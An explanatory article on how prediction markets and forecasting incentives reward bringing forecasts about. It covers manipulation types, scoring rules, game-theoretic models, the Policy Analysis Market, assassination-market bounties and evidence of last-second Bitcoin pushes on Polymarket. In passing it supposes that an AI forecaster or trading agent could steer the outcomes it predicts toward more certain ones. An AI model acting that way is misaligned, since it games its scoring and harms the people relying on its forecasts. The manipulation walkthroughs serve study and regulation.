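# When forecasts about AI become incentives to bring the forecast about

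## How can a forecast reward someone for making it come true?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The contracts cover elections, sports, the weather, economic figures and the AI industry, and many people who never trade treat the prices as forecasts. Trading on exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) puts the monthly volume on two platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, at under $5 billion in September 2025 and about $24 billion by April 2026.

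Paying a meteorologist for accurate rain forecasts does no harm, because she cannot make it rain. But people now bet on many events that somebody decides, and that person or a colleague may hold a contract on the outcome, which gives them a reason to bring about the result that pays. A forecaster whose pay or training depends on accuracy also has a reason to influence events, though that incentive favors different actions.

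### What a contract pays, and who decides

Suppose a contract covers whether Lab X releases its next model by 30 June. A Yes share pays $1 if it does and nothing otherwise, while a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. Together, the two shares always pay $1, so if Yes costs 40 cents, No should cost about 60. Someone who puts the chance of a release by then at 55 percent expects a Yes share to pay 55 cents on average, so they buy it for 40. Someone who puts the chance at 30 percent buys No.

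In real markets, Yes and No together can cost more than the dollar the pair pays out. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a live contract on the AI company's stock-market debut, showed a 66 percent chance of a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. A buyer would have paid 68.3 cents for Yes and 37.3 cents for No, or $1.056 for the pair. A quoted probability in a thin market is therefore accurate to within a few points at best.

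In 2004 the economist Charles Manski asked why the price should be a probability at all. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) answered with a simple model in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. A trader has wealth y and believes the event has probability q, while the price is π. If the trader has logarithmic utility (each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them), the best number of shares to buy is y(q − π) / π(1 − π), where a negative number means betting on No. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so the market balances when the price equals the average belief, because the gaps above and below it cancel. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average weighted by wealth. Under other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average, typically by less than a percentage point when beliefs are only moderately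 spread out. The difference is largest near $0 and $1.

It is easy to confuse the average probability people assign to an event with the share of people who think it likely. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62 percent of people thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that both figures are consistent with the same set of beliefs, since many people can think a candidate is only slightly ahead.

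Nobody in that model can affect the event. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) notes that the field generally assumes traders have no direct control over outcomes, though they may know more than the public. Its counterexample is a congressional staffer, who may know how a key vote will go and can also influence it.

A contract also needs a resolution source, which is the report, measurement or body that determines whether the event happened and so whether the contract pays out. For Lab X, it might be the lab's own website, a news agency or a ruling by the platform. If it is the website, Lab X both causes the event and reports it. The contract's wording also matters a good deal, because a preview for 500 selected customers may or may not count as a "release". Kalshi's rules call whoever supplies the deciding information the "source agency"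 and forbid its employees to trade on the contract, as the law firm Seward & Kissel explains in *When Content Becomes Confidential*.

### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

A forecast can also come from outside a market, by asking a person or an AI system for a probability and scoring the answer once the outcome is known. A badly chosen score can reward exaggeration. The standard remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states the condition formally. S(p, q) is the average score of a forecaster who reports p when the true chances are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum.

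The quadratic score is one such rule. The forecaster gets twice the probability they gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they gave. Suppose a forecaster believes Lab X has a 70 percent chance of releasing in time.

| Report for "Yes" | Score if released | Score if not | Average, at a true chance of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
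| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |

Shading the report towards caution or boldness worsens the expected score by the same 0.08 here. But the guarantee assumes that q, the chance of a release, stays fixed as the report p varies. It no longer holds if the forecaster can change that chance, whether through the report or through any other action.

### Five things that go wrong around one contract

Public debate about prediction markets tends to conflate several kinds of misconduct, along with one practice that need not be misconduct. The Lab X contract, priced at 40 cents, is enough to show how they differ.

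Suppose a rival company wants investors to believe that Lab X is behind schedule. It buys No shares until the price of Yes falls to 25 cents. Work at Lab X goes on as before, and the rival may well lose the money it bet. This is price manipulation, which means trading to move the market's forecast, regardless of what happens to the event. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) points out that politicians have done this by betting on themselves to look more likely to win.

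Suppose an engineer on the release team holds No shares and reports a fault she knows to be trivial, delaying the launch to July. Or suppose a manager who holds Yes shares drops a week of testing to make the date. Both have committed outcome manipulation, which means acting to change whether the predicted event happens. Such opportunities are fairly common. The law firm Katten describes a disciplinary case in which a candidate for governor of California had traded on Kalshi. A candidate can obviously affect how an election contract resolves, but that doesn't prove this candidate manipulated the outcome.

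Resolution manipulation changes the measurement, report or ruling that settles the contract, without changing the event itself. For example, if the model is not ready on 30 June, a Yes holder might pay a web contractor to put up a product page for an hour because the contract's rules name that page as the source. Holders who badger the platform into counting a closed preview as a release are also manipulating the resolution. On some contracts, the same price is both the event and the measurement, so the boundary with outcome manipulation disappears. Dai and colleagues study a Polymarket contract on whether Bitcoin will rise over five minutes, which settled on an outside price feed. They find evidence that some holders traded Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to tip the result.

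An accountant at Lab X who sees a launch party booked for 12 June and quietly buys Yes does not affect the release, because the model would have come out that day anyway. This is insider trading, which means trading on confidential knowledge of an outcome, with or without any power over it. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with insider trading. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, alleges that he used confidential company data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. It does not allege that he altered the data. OpenAI has dismissed an employee who, by the company's account, used confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

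The same person often has both knowledge of an outcome and power over it, which is one reason the categories blur. Seward & Kissel discuss a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast who traded on what would happen in the videos. An editor knows how a video ends and has some say in it. Kalshi treated the conduct as insider trading, fined him roughly $20,000 and suspended him for two years. US law can apply to either the knowledge or the power. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*, a law firm's note on a regulatory advisory of February 2026, lists influence over the outcome and misuse of confidential information as alternative grounds.

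Performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the probability of what it predicts, requires neither cheating nor a market. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes an 80 percent chance that Lab X will release a model by June. Lab Y reads the forecast and moves its own release earlier, and Lab X hurries to avoid coming second. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, while its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove accurate once readers had reacted. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and when there are several, accuracy alone does not determine which one the forecaster should publish.

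One of these can also lead to another. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a 2026 agent-based modelling study, raises the possibility that a large trader could push up a candidate's price in an election market, and that the price could then sway voters as a poll might. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal lists manipulation risk, weaknesses in settlement and the exploitation of inside information as separate concerns. The commission approved a final rule under the same title on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

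### When is it worth acting?

Suppose a trader holds N Yes shares, each paying $1, on an event with probability q. On average the holding will pay N × q dollars. If the trader can do something that raises the probability to q′, the holding will pay N × q′, so the act is worth

N(q′ − q).

A trader who cares only about money acts if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the act plus the expected penalty, or N(q′ − q) > c + rF. Here c is the effort or expense of the act, r is the chance of detection, and F is the size of the penalty.

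Suppose the manager at Lab X holds 20,000 Yes shares, bought for $8,000. Dropping the week of testing would raise the chance of a June release from 40 to 90 percent, which would add $10,000 to the expected value of her shares. Hiding what she did would take time and effort that she values at $1,000, and if she were discovered she would lose a job she values at $150,000. If she thinks the risk of discovery is 4 percent, her expected cost is $7,000, so she gains by dropping the testing. If she thinks it is 10 percent, her expected cost is $16,000, so she keeps the testing.

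The 40 cents she paid per share doesn't enter that calculation, because she has already spent it. Even a trader who badly overpaid gains by making the event more likely. The price does matter to someone who is deciding whether to buy shares and then influence the event. That person makes q′ minus the price on each share, less costs, and large purchases drive the price up. A holder of No shares gains by lowering the probability instead. That may be the more worrying side of the Lab X contract, since delaying a launch is usually easier than bringing one forward.

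A forecaster scored for accuracy has no side. If the true chance of release is q and the forecaster reports it honestly, the average quadratic score is q² + (1 − q)². Set beside it the average profit of a trader who bought one Yes share at 40 cents:

| True chance of release | Trader's average profit | Forecaster's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10% | −$0.30 | 0.82 |
| 40% | $0.00 | 0.52 |
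| 50% | $0.10 | 0.50 |
| 90% | $0.50 | 0.82 |
| 100% | $0.60 | 1.00 |

The trader benefits more the further the chance of release rises above the price paid, whereas the forecaster wants that chance to be close to either 0 or 100 percent and does equally well at both. Moving the chance from 40 to 50 percent earns the trader ten cents but leaves the forecaster slightly worse off, because an outcome with even odds is the hardest to predict.

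The trader's and the forecaster's incentives differ most when an outcome is unlikely. If Yes costs 5 cents, a trader who can force a June release makes 95 cents on every share, so traders profit most from causing unlikely outcomes. The forecaster needs only the smaller change of ruling out the remaining 5 percent chance of a release, which raises its average score from 0.905 to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as an incentive to bring about outcomes with lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty. The incentive exists whether the forecaster influences the outcome through the published number or through some other act, but working out its strength takes careful mathematics when the forecast itself is the influence.

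### Who might respond

Both N and q′ − q have to be large enough, so the incentive matters most for people who have both a stake and some leverage. Employees are the obvious candidates, because an engineer or a marketing manager can easily shift a date by a few days and would find a few thousand dollars worth having. A firm has far more leverage, since Lab X sets its own release date, but its stake is usually trivial. Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation had drawn about $319,000 in total trading, while traders expected the company to be worth more than a trillion dollars. Winning part of that $319,000 would not give a finance director a reason to reprice a share offering. Outside bettors usually cannot affect the launch, so their natural target is the resolution source, or a contract like the five-minute Bitcoin one, where anyone with enough money can move the measured price by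 trading.

AI agents already hold market positions of their own. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six AI models $10,000 and let them trade on Kalshi, and later on Polymarket too, over 57 days from January to March 2026. The Kalshi contracts included some on AI model rankings. All six models lost money on Kalshi, between 16 and 31 percent. They also had almost no means of influencing the outcomes they bet on, because the experimenters limited them to trading, web search and note-taking, and kept their positions small relative to the market. An agent that trades and can also send email, publish text or commit code at Lab X would have more ways to influence an outcome. An AI system can also have a stake in an outcome without trading, if its developers train it by scoring its forecasts against what later happens.

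## When does it pay to bet on an outcome one can influence?

The manager at Lab X weighed her gain against her costs as if she were acting alone. But other people may also be trying to influence the event, some of them in the opposite direction, and whoever takes the other side of her bet may suspect that she is influencing it. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both complications, often with a company's internal market in mind, because the traders there are also the people doing the work.

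### A market among colleagues

Hewlett-Packard and Google were early users of internal prediction markets, where employees can bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of outcome manipulation in such a market. In their model, each trader starts with a belief about the project's chances, receives some private information, and then chooses how many shares to hold and how hard to push the project towards success or failure.

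A push of size m adds m to the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A push of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which takes a project from 50 to 60 percent, but one at 1 percent only to about 1.5 percent. Negative pushes are sabotage and cost the same as positive ones. Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. Everyone knows that everyone else can push. Traders dislike risk to a degree that doesn't change with their wealth, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. They also take the market price as given. Ottaviani and Sørensen concede that this may be unrealistic, but it keeps price manipulation out of the model.

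In equilibrium, people who hold Yes shares help the project and people who hold No shares hinder it. Each trader pushes up to the point where

c′(m) = (π − p) / A.

Here c′(m) is the cost of the last bit of effort, π is the trader's own probability of success, p is the price and A is the trader's aversion to risk. A trader whose probability equals the price holds no shares and makes no effort to influence the outcome. The further a trader's probability is from the price, the more they bet and the more effort they make.

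Suppose two equally cautious colleagues trade at a price of 20 cents. The optimist puts the chance of success at one in three and the pessimist at one in nine, so their estimates are about 13 and 9 percentage points from the price. If the cost of effort grows with its square, the optimist works one and a half times as hard for success as the pessimist works against it, and four-fifths of their combined effort cancels out. The company gets almost nothing for their effort, some of which was sabotage.

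With two equally cautious traders, the remaining fifth is a net push that raises the chance of success when the price is below 50 cents and lowers it when the price is above. A push changes a probability fastest near 50 percent, so the trader whose belief is closer to 50 percent has more to gain from pushing. The net push never moves the price past 50 cents, but it is still awkward for a manager, because opening a market on a project that is likely to finish on time makes it slightly less likely to do so.

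The price in this model is still a sound probability because it reflects all the private information and all the attempts to influence the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that this depends on their assumption about risk, and they expect manipulation to bias the price under other assumptions. They also leave open whether a company is better off with the market, since the manager learns something from the price and the traders get to bet on their disagreements.

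### When two people decide the outcome

When only a few people control an event, they may be able to cooperate without speaking. In *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), Chakraborty and Das study the smallest case, a two-player game they introduced in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*.

Alice and Bob each have a private piece of evidence that points to either 0 or 1. An automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade, sets the opening price of a share at 50 cents. Alice trades first and can move the price wherever she likes. Bob may or may not trade after her, and Alice knows the probability that he will. Then both cast a "vote" of 0 or 1, and a share pays the average of the two votes in dollars. The vote stands for whatever each person contributes to the outcome, such as an engineer doing her part of a launch or neglecting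 it. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his evidence. Alice always does whatever earns her the most money, and so does Bob if he trades.

Under the quadratic version of the market, a trader earns the squared error of the old price minus the squared error of the new one. Suppose Alice raises the price from 50 to 75 cents. She now gains from a high outcome, so Bob can be sure that she will vote 1. The share then pays $1 if he also votes 1 and 50 cents if he votes 0. Either way, he can move the price from 75 cents to the payout and earn 0.25², or 0.0625. He therefore has no reason to vote against her, and in equilibrium he votes 1. Alice earns 0.5² − 0.25², or 0.1875.

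She can't safely take more. If she raised the price to 90 cents, Bob would earn only 0.01 by agreeing but 0.16 by voting against her. He would vote against her, and she would lose 0.16. Alice therefore profits most at the price that leaves Bob just enough to make him cooperate. How they split the profit depends on the market maker's scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Price Alice sets | Alice's share of the profit | Bob's share |
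|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 20¢ or 80¢ | 68% | 32% |
| Quadratic | 25¢ or 75¢ | 75% | 25% |
| Spherical | 27¢ or 73¢ | 78% | 22% |

In this collusive equilibrium, Bob's evidence doesn't affect what he does. Alice uses hers only to choose which way to bet, and she bets on the way an honest Bob would probably vote, in case he doesn't trade.

The other equilibrium arises when Bob is very likely to stay out of the market. Alice then has to forecast an honest vote, and she sets the price at the outcome she expects. As long as her evidence has some bearing on Bob's, an observer can infer her evidence from the price. Even then, she may vote against that evidence to match Bob's vote.

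This happens only if Bob will almost certainly not trade. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, with the logarithmic rule and evidence that is right 60 percent of the time, the players collude whenever Bob's chance of trading is above 17 percent. If the evidence is right 90 percent of the time, they collude whenever it is above 4 percent.

Checking the final prices against the outcomes would not expose the collusion, because Bob's trade moves the price to exactly what the share will pay, which makes the market look perfectly accurate. Extra traders with no say in the outcome do not help much either. Those who trade before Alice only change the price she starts from, and those who trade after Bob change nothing. Adding honest people who help decide the outcome makes a difference, because Bob's choice then depends on his evidence and his trade reveals that evidence. However, a version of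 each equilibrium still exists.

### How much the market can pay

Alice and Bob take their profit from a market maker that accepts every trade but can lose only a limited amount. That limit also caps what a manipulator can earn. The cap is easy to calculate under the constant product rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi describe as the pricing method on the forecasting site Manifold.

The market maker holds y Yes shares and n No shares, and the price of Yes is n/(n + y). A trader who wants Yes shares pays x dollars. The market maker turns the money into x Yes shares and x No shares, since a pair is always worth a dollar. It then hands over Yes shares until the product of its two holdings is back at n × y. The trader ends up with x(n + x + y)/(n + x) shares. If the trader can force the event to happen, every one of them pays $1, and subtracting the x dollars spent leaves a profit of

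xy / (n + x).

Suppose the market maker starts with 5,000 shares of each kind, so that Yes costs 50 cents.

| Spent | Yes shares received | Price afterwards | Profit if the trader forces "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,833 | 59¢ | $833 |
| $5,000 | 7,500 | 80¢ | $2,500 |
| $20,000 | 24,000 | 96¢ | $4,000 |
| $100,000 | 104,762 | 99.8¢ | $4,762 |

The profit stays below $5,000, however much the trader spends, because the market maker had only 5,000 Yes shares to lose. If the effort and risk of forcing the event outweigh $5,000, nobody gains by doing it for this contract alone.

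The cap on profit is higher for unlikely events. If the product of the holdings is the same but Yes costs 10 cents, the market maker has 15,000 Yes shares and about 1,667 No shares. Spending $1,000 on Yes then earns a profit of $5,625 if the event happens, and the cap is $15,000.

The cap applies only if nobody else trades. Other people may see Yes at 80 cents, think it too high and buy No. That pushes the price back down, and the manipulator can buy more Yes, this time at those traders' expense. A manipulator can therefore earn much more on a contract that other people keep trading than on a neglected one with the same market maker.

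### Do wary traders protect a market?

Sensible traders may stay away if they know that Lab X's chief executive can trade on her own launch date, which would leave her nobody to win money from. A more precise version of this argument is that an event one trader fully controls should trade near 50 percent, because at any other price she can buy the cheaper side and make it win. If Yes costs 70 cents, for example, she buys No for 30 cents and cancels the launch. She has no preference only when each side costs 50 cents, and if she then launches half the time, the price is accurate.

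This works only if she cares about nothing except the bet, can trade on either side, and would spend the same to launch as to cancel. Suppose she can buy 10,000 shares and launching costs her $4,000 more than cancelling. At a Yes price of 30 cents, she makes $3,000 whether she buys Yes and launches or buys No and cancels, so the price should settle there instead. Most executives also have far more to gain or lose from a launch than from any bet, so the price should then mainly reflect the business reasons for launching.

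Even where the 50 percent claim is right, it isn't much comfort. She still makes 50 cents on every share at someone else's expense, and the launch might have been close to certain without the market.

Other traders could stop her by staying away, since she would then have nothing to win, but the market would also produce no useful forecast. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe how this can happen in a chapter of *Information Markets*, edited by Hahn and Tetlock (2006). When too many traders have inside knowledge, market makers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices. Only outsiders with extreme opinions still find it worth trading, and the market can unravel. Many people keep trading anyway, out of overconfidence or because they enjoy a gamble.

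The economist Robin Hanson makes a more optimistic argument in the same collection. People who trade for reasons other than information, known as noise traders, lose money on average, and their losses attract people who know more. Someone who bets to distort a price is also a noise trader, so on average the attempt can make the price more accurate. This is a fairly persuasive reply to worries about price manipulation, but it doesn't apply to outcome manipulation, because a trader who can decide the outcome is the best-informed person in the market and wins money from the others.

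Dai and colleagues model contracts like the five-minute Bitcoin one in a market where everyone expects manipulation. The more often Bitcoin dealers expect a last-second push, the less they move their prices in response to a late order. The manipulator therefore still acts, but only some of the time, at the rate that brings the most profit overall.

Manipulation also hurts ordinary buyers of the contract rather than its market maker. In the model, the market maker charges no spread to protect itself and even gains. Once anyone has bought the contract, Bitcoin dealers suspect that late orders on the buyer's side are attempts to move the price, so they discount them, which tilts the closing price against the buyer. A manipulator can offset the tilt by pushing the price herself, but an ordinary buyer can't. Ordinary traders on Polymarket's five-minute contract kept trading anyway, and lost $7.6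 million over two months in the periods that Dai and colleagues classify as manipulated.

A defense against one method of manipulation may do nothing about another. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) points out that a more robust price index makes it more expensive to push the price briefly, but doesn't reduce the incentive to bribe a participant in the event. Bribery also lets a bettor who has no influence over the outcome pay someone who does.

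### Is sabotage easier than success?

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that helping and hindering are equally costly, and Chakraborty and Das assume that each player can choose 0 or 1 at no cost. Most real projects, however, are easier to spoil than to finish. If a launch depends on ten independent tasks, each with a 95 percent chance of being done on time, the chance that all ten are on time is about 60 percent. An engineer who makes certain that her own task is on time raises that chance to 63 percent, but one who makes certain that it is late lowers the chance to zero. With 1,000 shares on the appropriate side, each paying $1 if that side wins, helping is worth about $30 to her and delaying about $600.

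Other contracts are easier to push toward Yes. If a contract is on whether any of ten labs will suffer a data leak this year, someone who wants Yes needs to cause only one leak, while someone who wants No has to prevent all of them. The danger therefore depends heavily on the wording. It is mostly on the No side if everything has to go right for Yes to win, and mostly on the Yes side if a single incident is enough. For contracts on violence, it is mostly on the Yes side, since one successful attack is enough.

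However, causing damage isn't always enough to win the bet. Hanson's chapter in the Hahn and Tetlock collection describes Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002, he set off a destructive program on about 1,000 company computers after spending $20,000 on options that would pay if the share price fell. He did $3 million of damage, but the share price held and he was soon caught. He would have won if he had instead bet that the computers would fail that month.

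### The Policy Analysis Market

Fears of this kind helped end a US government project in 2003. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was preparing to open the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on events in the Middle East. Two senators attacked it at a press conference on 28 July, transcribed in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003). The project's website listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan as possible contracts. According to the senators, anyone could register with a username, and the site promised that DARPA would have no access to traders' identities or funds. The organizers hoped for 10,000 traders by January.

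Wyden explained the danger with a contract on the assassination of a "Prime Minister X". People who bought at 5 cents would make 95 cents a share if he died. Wyden argued that terrorists could bet on attacks they were already planning, which is insider trading, and use the winnings to pay for more. They could also place false bets to mislead the authorities, which is price manipulation. Other critics feared outcome manipulation, in which people would commit attacks to win bets. Wyden and Dorgan also had objections that no safeguard could meet. Both thought betting on atrocities was morally wrong, and Dorgan added that it would offend allies such as Jordan.

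DARPA shut the program down the next day, according to *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program* (2003), published by Ron Wyden's Senate office. The Washington Times (2003) quoted the agency's director, Tony Tether, as saying the project had faced "daunting technical and market challenges", including whether terrorists could manipulate the markets.

People still disagree about what the market would have listed. Hanson, who had co-written a paper on its design, maintained that it would have covered broad trends, such as how the departure of US troops would affect the chance of unrest in Saudi Arabia. Rasooly and Rozzi likewise note that traders could not have bet on the place or time of terrorist attacks. But the senators took their examples from the project's own website, and one person with a gun could have decided the outcome of the Arafat contract.

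A contract on someone's death can also work as a bounty, which is the idea behind an assassination market. Suppose 1,000 people want a politician dead, and each buys 100 shares in his survival at 95 cents, for a total of $95,000. A killer buys the 100,000 matching shares in his death for $5,000 and collects $100,000 after murdering him. The bettors don't have to hire the killer or learn who he is. People are ordinarily wary of betting against someone who can influence the outcome, but these bettors are happy to lose and can make the prize as large as they like.

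Replying in his chapter for Hahn and Tetlock, Hanson acknowledges that people can profit from harm through a contract, as when they murder for life insurance. But in 2006 he knew of nobody who had profited from sabotage through financial markets. People had suspected such trades around the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, but no evidence of them emerged. He thought the main obstacle was secrecy, because people with money and people able to do the damage have trouble finding each other safely. Prices move for many reasons, so a backer would need a series of attacks to be fairly sure of a profit, and would risk exposure with every new recruit. Prediction markets were also too small to offer much reward.

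This reply is strong when applied to terrorism. Anyone able to stage a major attack could already bet on it in the stock market, where far more money was available. The reply is weaker for small events, as Hanson recognized. His example was a company market on a project deadline, where many employees might be able to cause a delay. An engineer with some savings needs no backer or recruits, so she can keep her plan secret much more easily. Prediction markets have also grown enormously since 2006, which weakens the point about their small size.

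For the deadline market, he proposed limiting each person's bets. Suppose an employee stands to gain $200 in professional reputation if the project finishes on time, and the company thinks a stake of $100 is enough to keep him honest. The company could let him buy a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, since he would still be $100 better off if it finished on time. An employee with nothing to gain from the project's success could not safely bet against it, so the company would first have to give him a bonus for finishing on time. The limit fails if an employee can trade through a second account or have a friend place the bet.

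## Have traders caused or faked the outcomes they bet on?

In 2006, Hanson knew of no profitable sabotage. There is now strong statistical evidence that traders have decided the outcomes of their own bets, though they only had to move the price of Bitcoin for a few seconds. The other well-known cases outside the AI industry involve a weather sensor, a war reporter, a pitch invader and a vote among holders of a digital token, and an important part of each case is still unproved.

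### The five-minute Bitcoin contract

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 on "Up" if the price at the end is at or above the price at the start, and $1 on "Down" otherwise. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. From the launch on 12 February 2026 until early August, the start and end prices were each a single snapshot from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

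Combining prices from several exchanges gives less protection than it seems to, because a manipulator doesn't have to move each exchange separately. Traders who profit from price gaps keep the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of one another, so a large order on Binance, which trades the most Bitcoin, moves the combined price too. Bitcoin's price also usually changes little in five minutes. Dai and colleagues found a median change of 0.066 percent, so a small push can change the winner of a close contract.

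Suppose Bitcoin starts at $80,000 and has slipped to $79,990 with ten seconds left. A trader with 10,000 Up shares is about to lose everything she paid for them. She buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin, which lifts the price to $80,010, and her shares pay $10,000. If the price falls back to $79,990 before she can sell the Bitcoin, she loses at most $425 on it, plus trading fees.

The three researchers, from Stanford University and Singapore Management University, posted their paper in July 2026 and revised it in November. They had records of 16,073 of these contracts, from the launch to 8 April 2026, and of Bitcoin trading on Binance in the same minutes. For comparison, they used Binance trading from 1 July to 8 October 2025, before Polymarket launched any contracts of this type.

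They split each five-minute period into thirty ten-second slices and measured the net order flow in each, which is the size of the gap between purchases and sales. In the 2025 data, the last slice looked much like the earlier ones. Once people could bet on the five-minute price, net order flow in the last slice rose by 50 percent relative to the earlier part of the same period. The price also moved 15 percent more in those final seconds, and about a tenth of the move reversed in the next ten seconds.

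Something else about Binance trading could have changed between October and February, so a before-and-after comparison isn't enough on its own. A better test compares contracts from the same two months. In about 6 percent of them, an Up share cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, so either side could still win. The final surge in net order flow was typically 3.9 times as large in those contracts as in the rest, and about a quarter of the final price move reversed. Manipulators would behave like this, because pushing the price wastes money when the winner is beyond doubt. People trading on real news about Bitcoin would have no reason to trade more when a contract was close, and the price changes they caused would tend to last.

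To test whether the pushes changed who won, Dai and colleagues selected the tenth of contracts with the most one-sided trading at the end. In these 1,613 contracts, net order flow in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times its typical level earlier in the same contract. A disproportionate number fell at weekends and overnight, when trading is thin and the same amount of money moves the price more. They selected the contracts using only Binance trades, so the selection didn't depend on which side won.

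When Polymarket traders priced one side of an ordinary contract at 90 cents or more with ten seconds left, the other side won 1 percent of the time. In 304 of the selected contracts that were similarly priced, the final burst of Bitcoin trading favored the unlikely side. That side won 34 percent of the time, or about 100 times in two months.

Hedging is a possible innocent explanation for the late Bitcoin purchases, but it fits the evidence poorly. A professional trader who has sold a lot of Up shares will lose money if Bitcoin rises, so they might buy Bitcoin as protection and unintentionally tip the contract. When one side already costs 90 cents or more, however, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of the shares, so there is little to protect against. Traders who wanted protection would also buy Bitcoin gradually as they sold Up shares. In the selected contracts that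 ended with a push upwards, Binance instead showed slight net selling of about $46,000 after 215 seconds, then net purchases of about $1.7 million in the last ten seconds.

The surge also largely disappeared after Polymarket began settling the contract on a 60-second average in August 2026, which would be hard to explain if the surge were unrelated to the bets.

### How much did the manipulators make?

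Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, under wallet addresses instead of names. Dai and colleagues label a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the selected contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 qualified, and together they gained $8.2 million on the selected contracts, or about $5,100 per contract. Professional market makers lost only $0.6 million of that, partly because they withdrew their offers as close contracts neared the end. Ordinary traders lost almost all the rest.

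The evidence for these totals is weaker than the evidence that the pushes happened. A wallet had to be profitable to count as a manipulator, so the group was bound to look successful and probably includes some traders who were just lucky. Excluding these winners also makes the other traders' results look worse. The 821 wallets roughly broke even on the other 14,460 contracts, as a lucky group would too. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the thresholds, but any rule that selects for profit has this problem. The $8.2 million also leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses the manipulators made on the Bitcoin they bought and sold.

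Press reports often gave a much smaller figure. In *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, Heid (2026) reported a net transfer of about $1.28 million from ordinary traders and described the $8.2 million as the manipulators' gross gains. This conflicts with the November version of the paper, in which both sides' totals are net and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the selected contracts.

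The Binance records include the price, size and direction of each order but not who placed it, so Dai and colleagues could not match a winning wallet to the Bitcoin trade that made it win. Some traders very likely pushed the price deliberately, but the evidence against any particular wallet is much weaker.

### Why the fifteen-minute contract was safer

Polymarket had launched a fifteen-minute version in October 2025, four months before the five-minute one, with the same settlement method. It ended only on the quarter-hour, so Dai and colleagues could compare quarter-hours with the other five-minute marks, before and after the launch. Net order flow in the last ten seconds rose by only 7 percent, and they found no extra price movement or reversal afterwards.

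That average might have hidden manipulation in a few close contracts, so they also looked at 229 fifteen-minute contracts that were still near even odds at the end. Final order flow was about 27 percent higher in these contracts than in the others, a small difference compared with the 3.9-fold one for the five-minute contract, and again there was no extra reversal. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price in fifteen minutes than in five, so the same push is less likely to change the winner.

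Every third five-minute contract ends at the same moment as a fifteen-minute one, so a single push can win both bets. When both contracts were close, the final surge was about 48 times as large as in an ordinary contract, though both were close only 11 times.

Similar contracts are spreading to other assets. Kalshi listed fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026, and the exchange operator Cboe began listing yes-or-no contracts on the S&P 500 stock index in June. The stock contracts run for a day or longer, and far more money trades in the underlying shares, so Dai and colleagues leave open whether traders could manipulate them in the same way.

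### The Super Bowl pitch invader

At the Super Bowl on 7 February 2021, a man caused the event he said he had bet on. Yuri Andrade ran across the field in a pink swimsuit in the fourth quarter. The offshore bookmaker Bovada had been taking bets on whether a fan would run onto the field, at odds that paid $7.50 in profit for every dollar staked, equivalent to a prediction-market Yes share costing about 12 cents. Andrade said afterwards that he had staked $50,000 to win $375,000, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Offshore sportsbook refunds bets on Super Bowl streaker* (2021).

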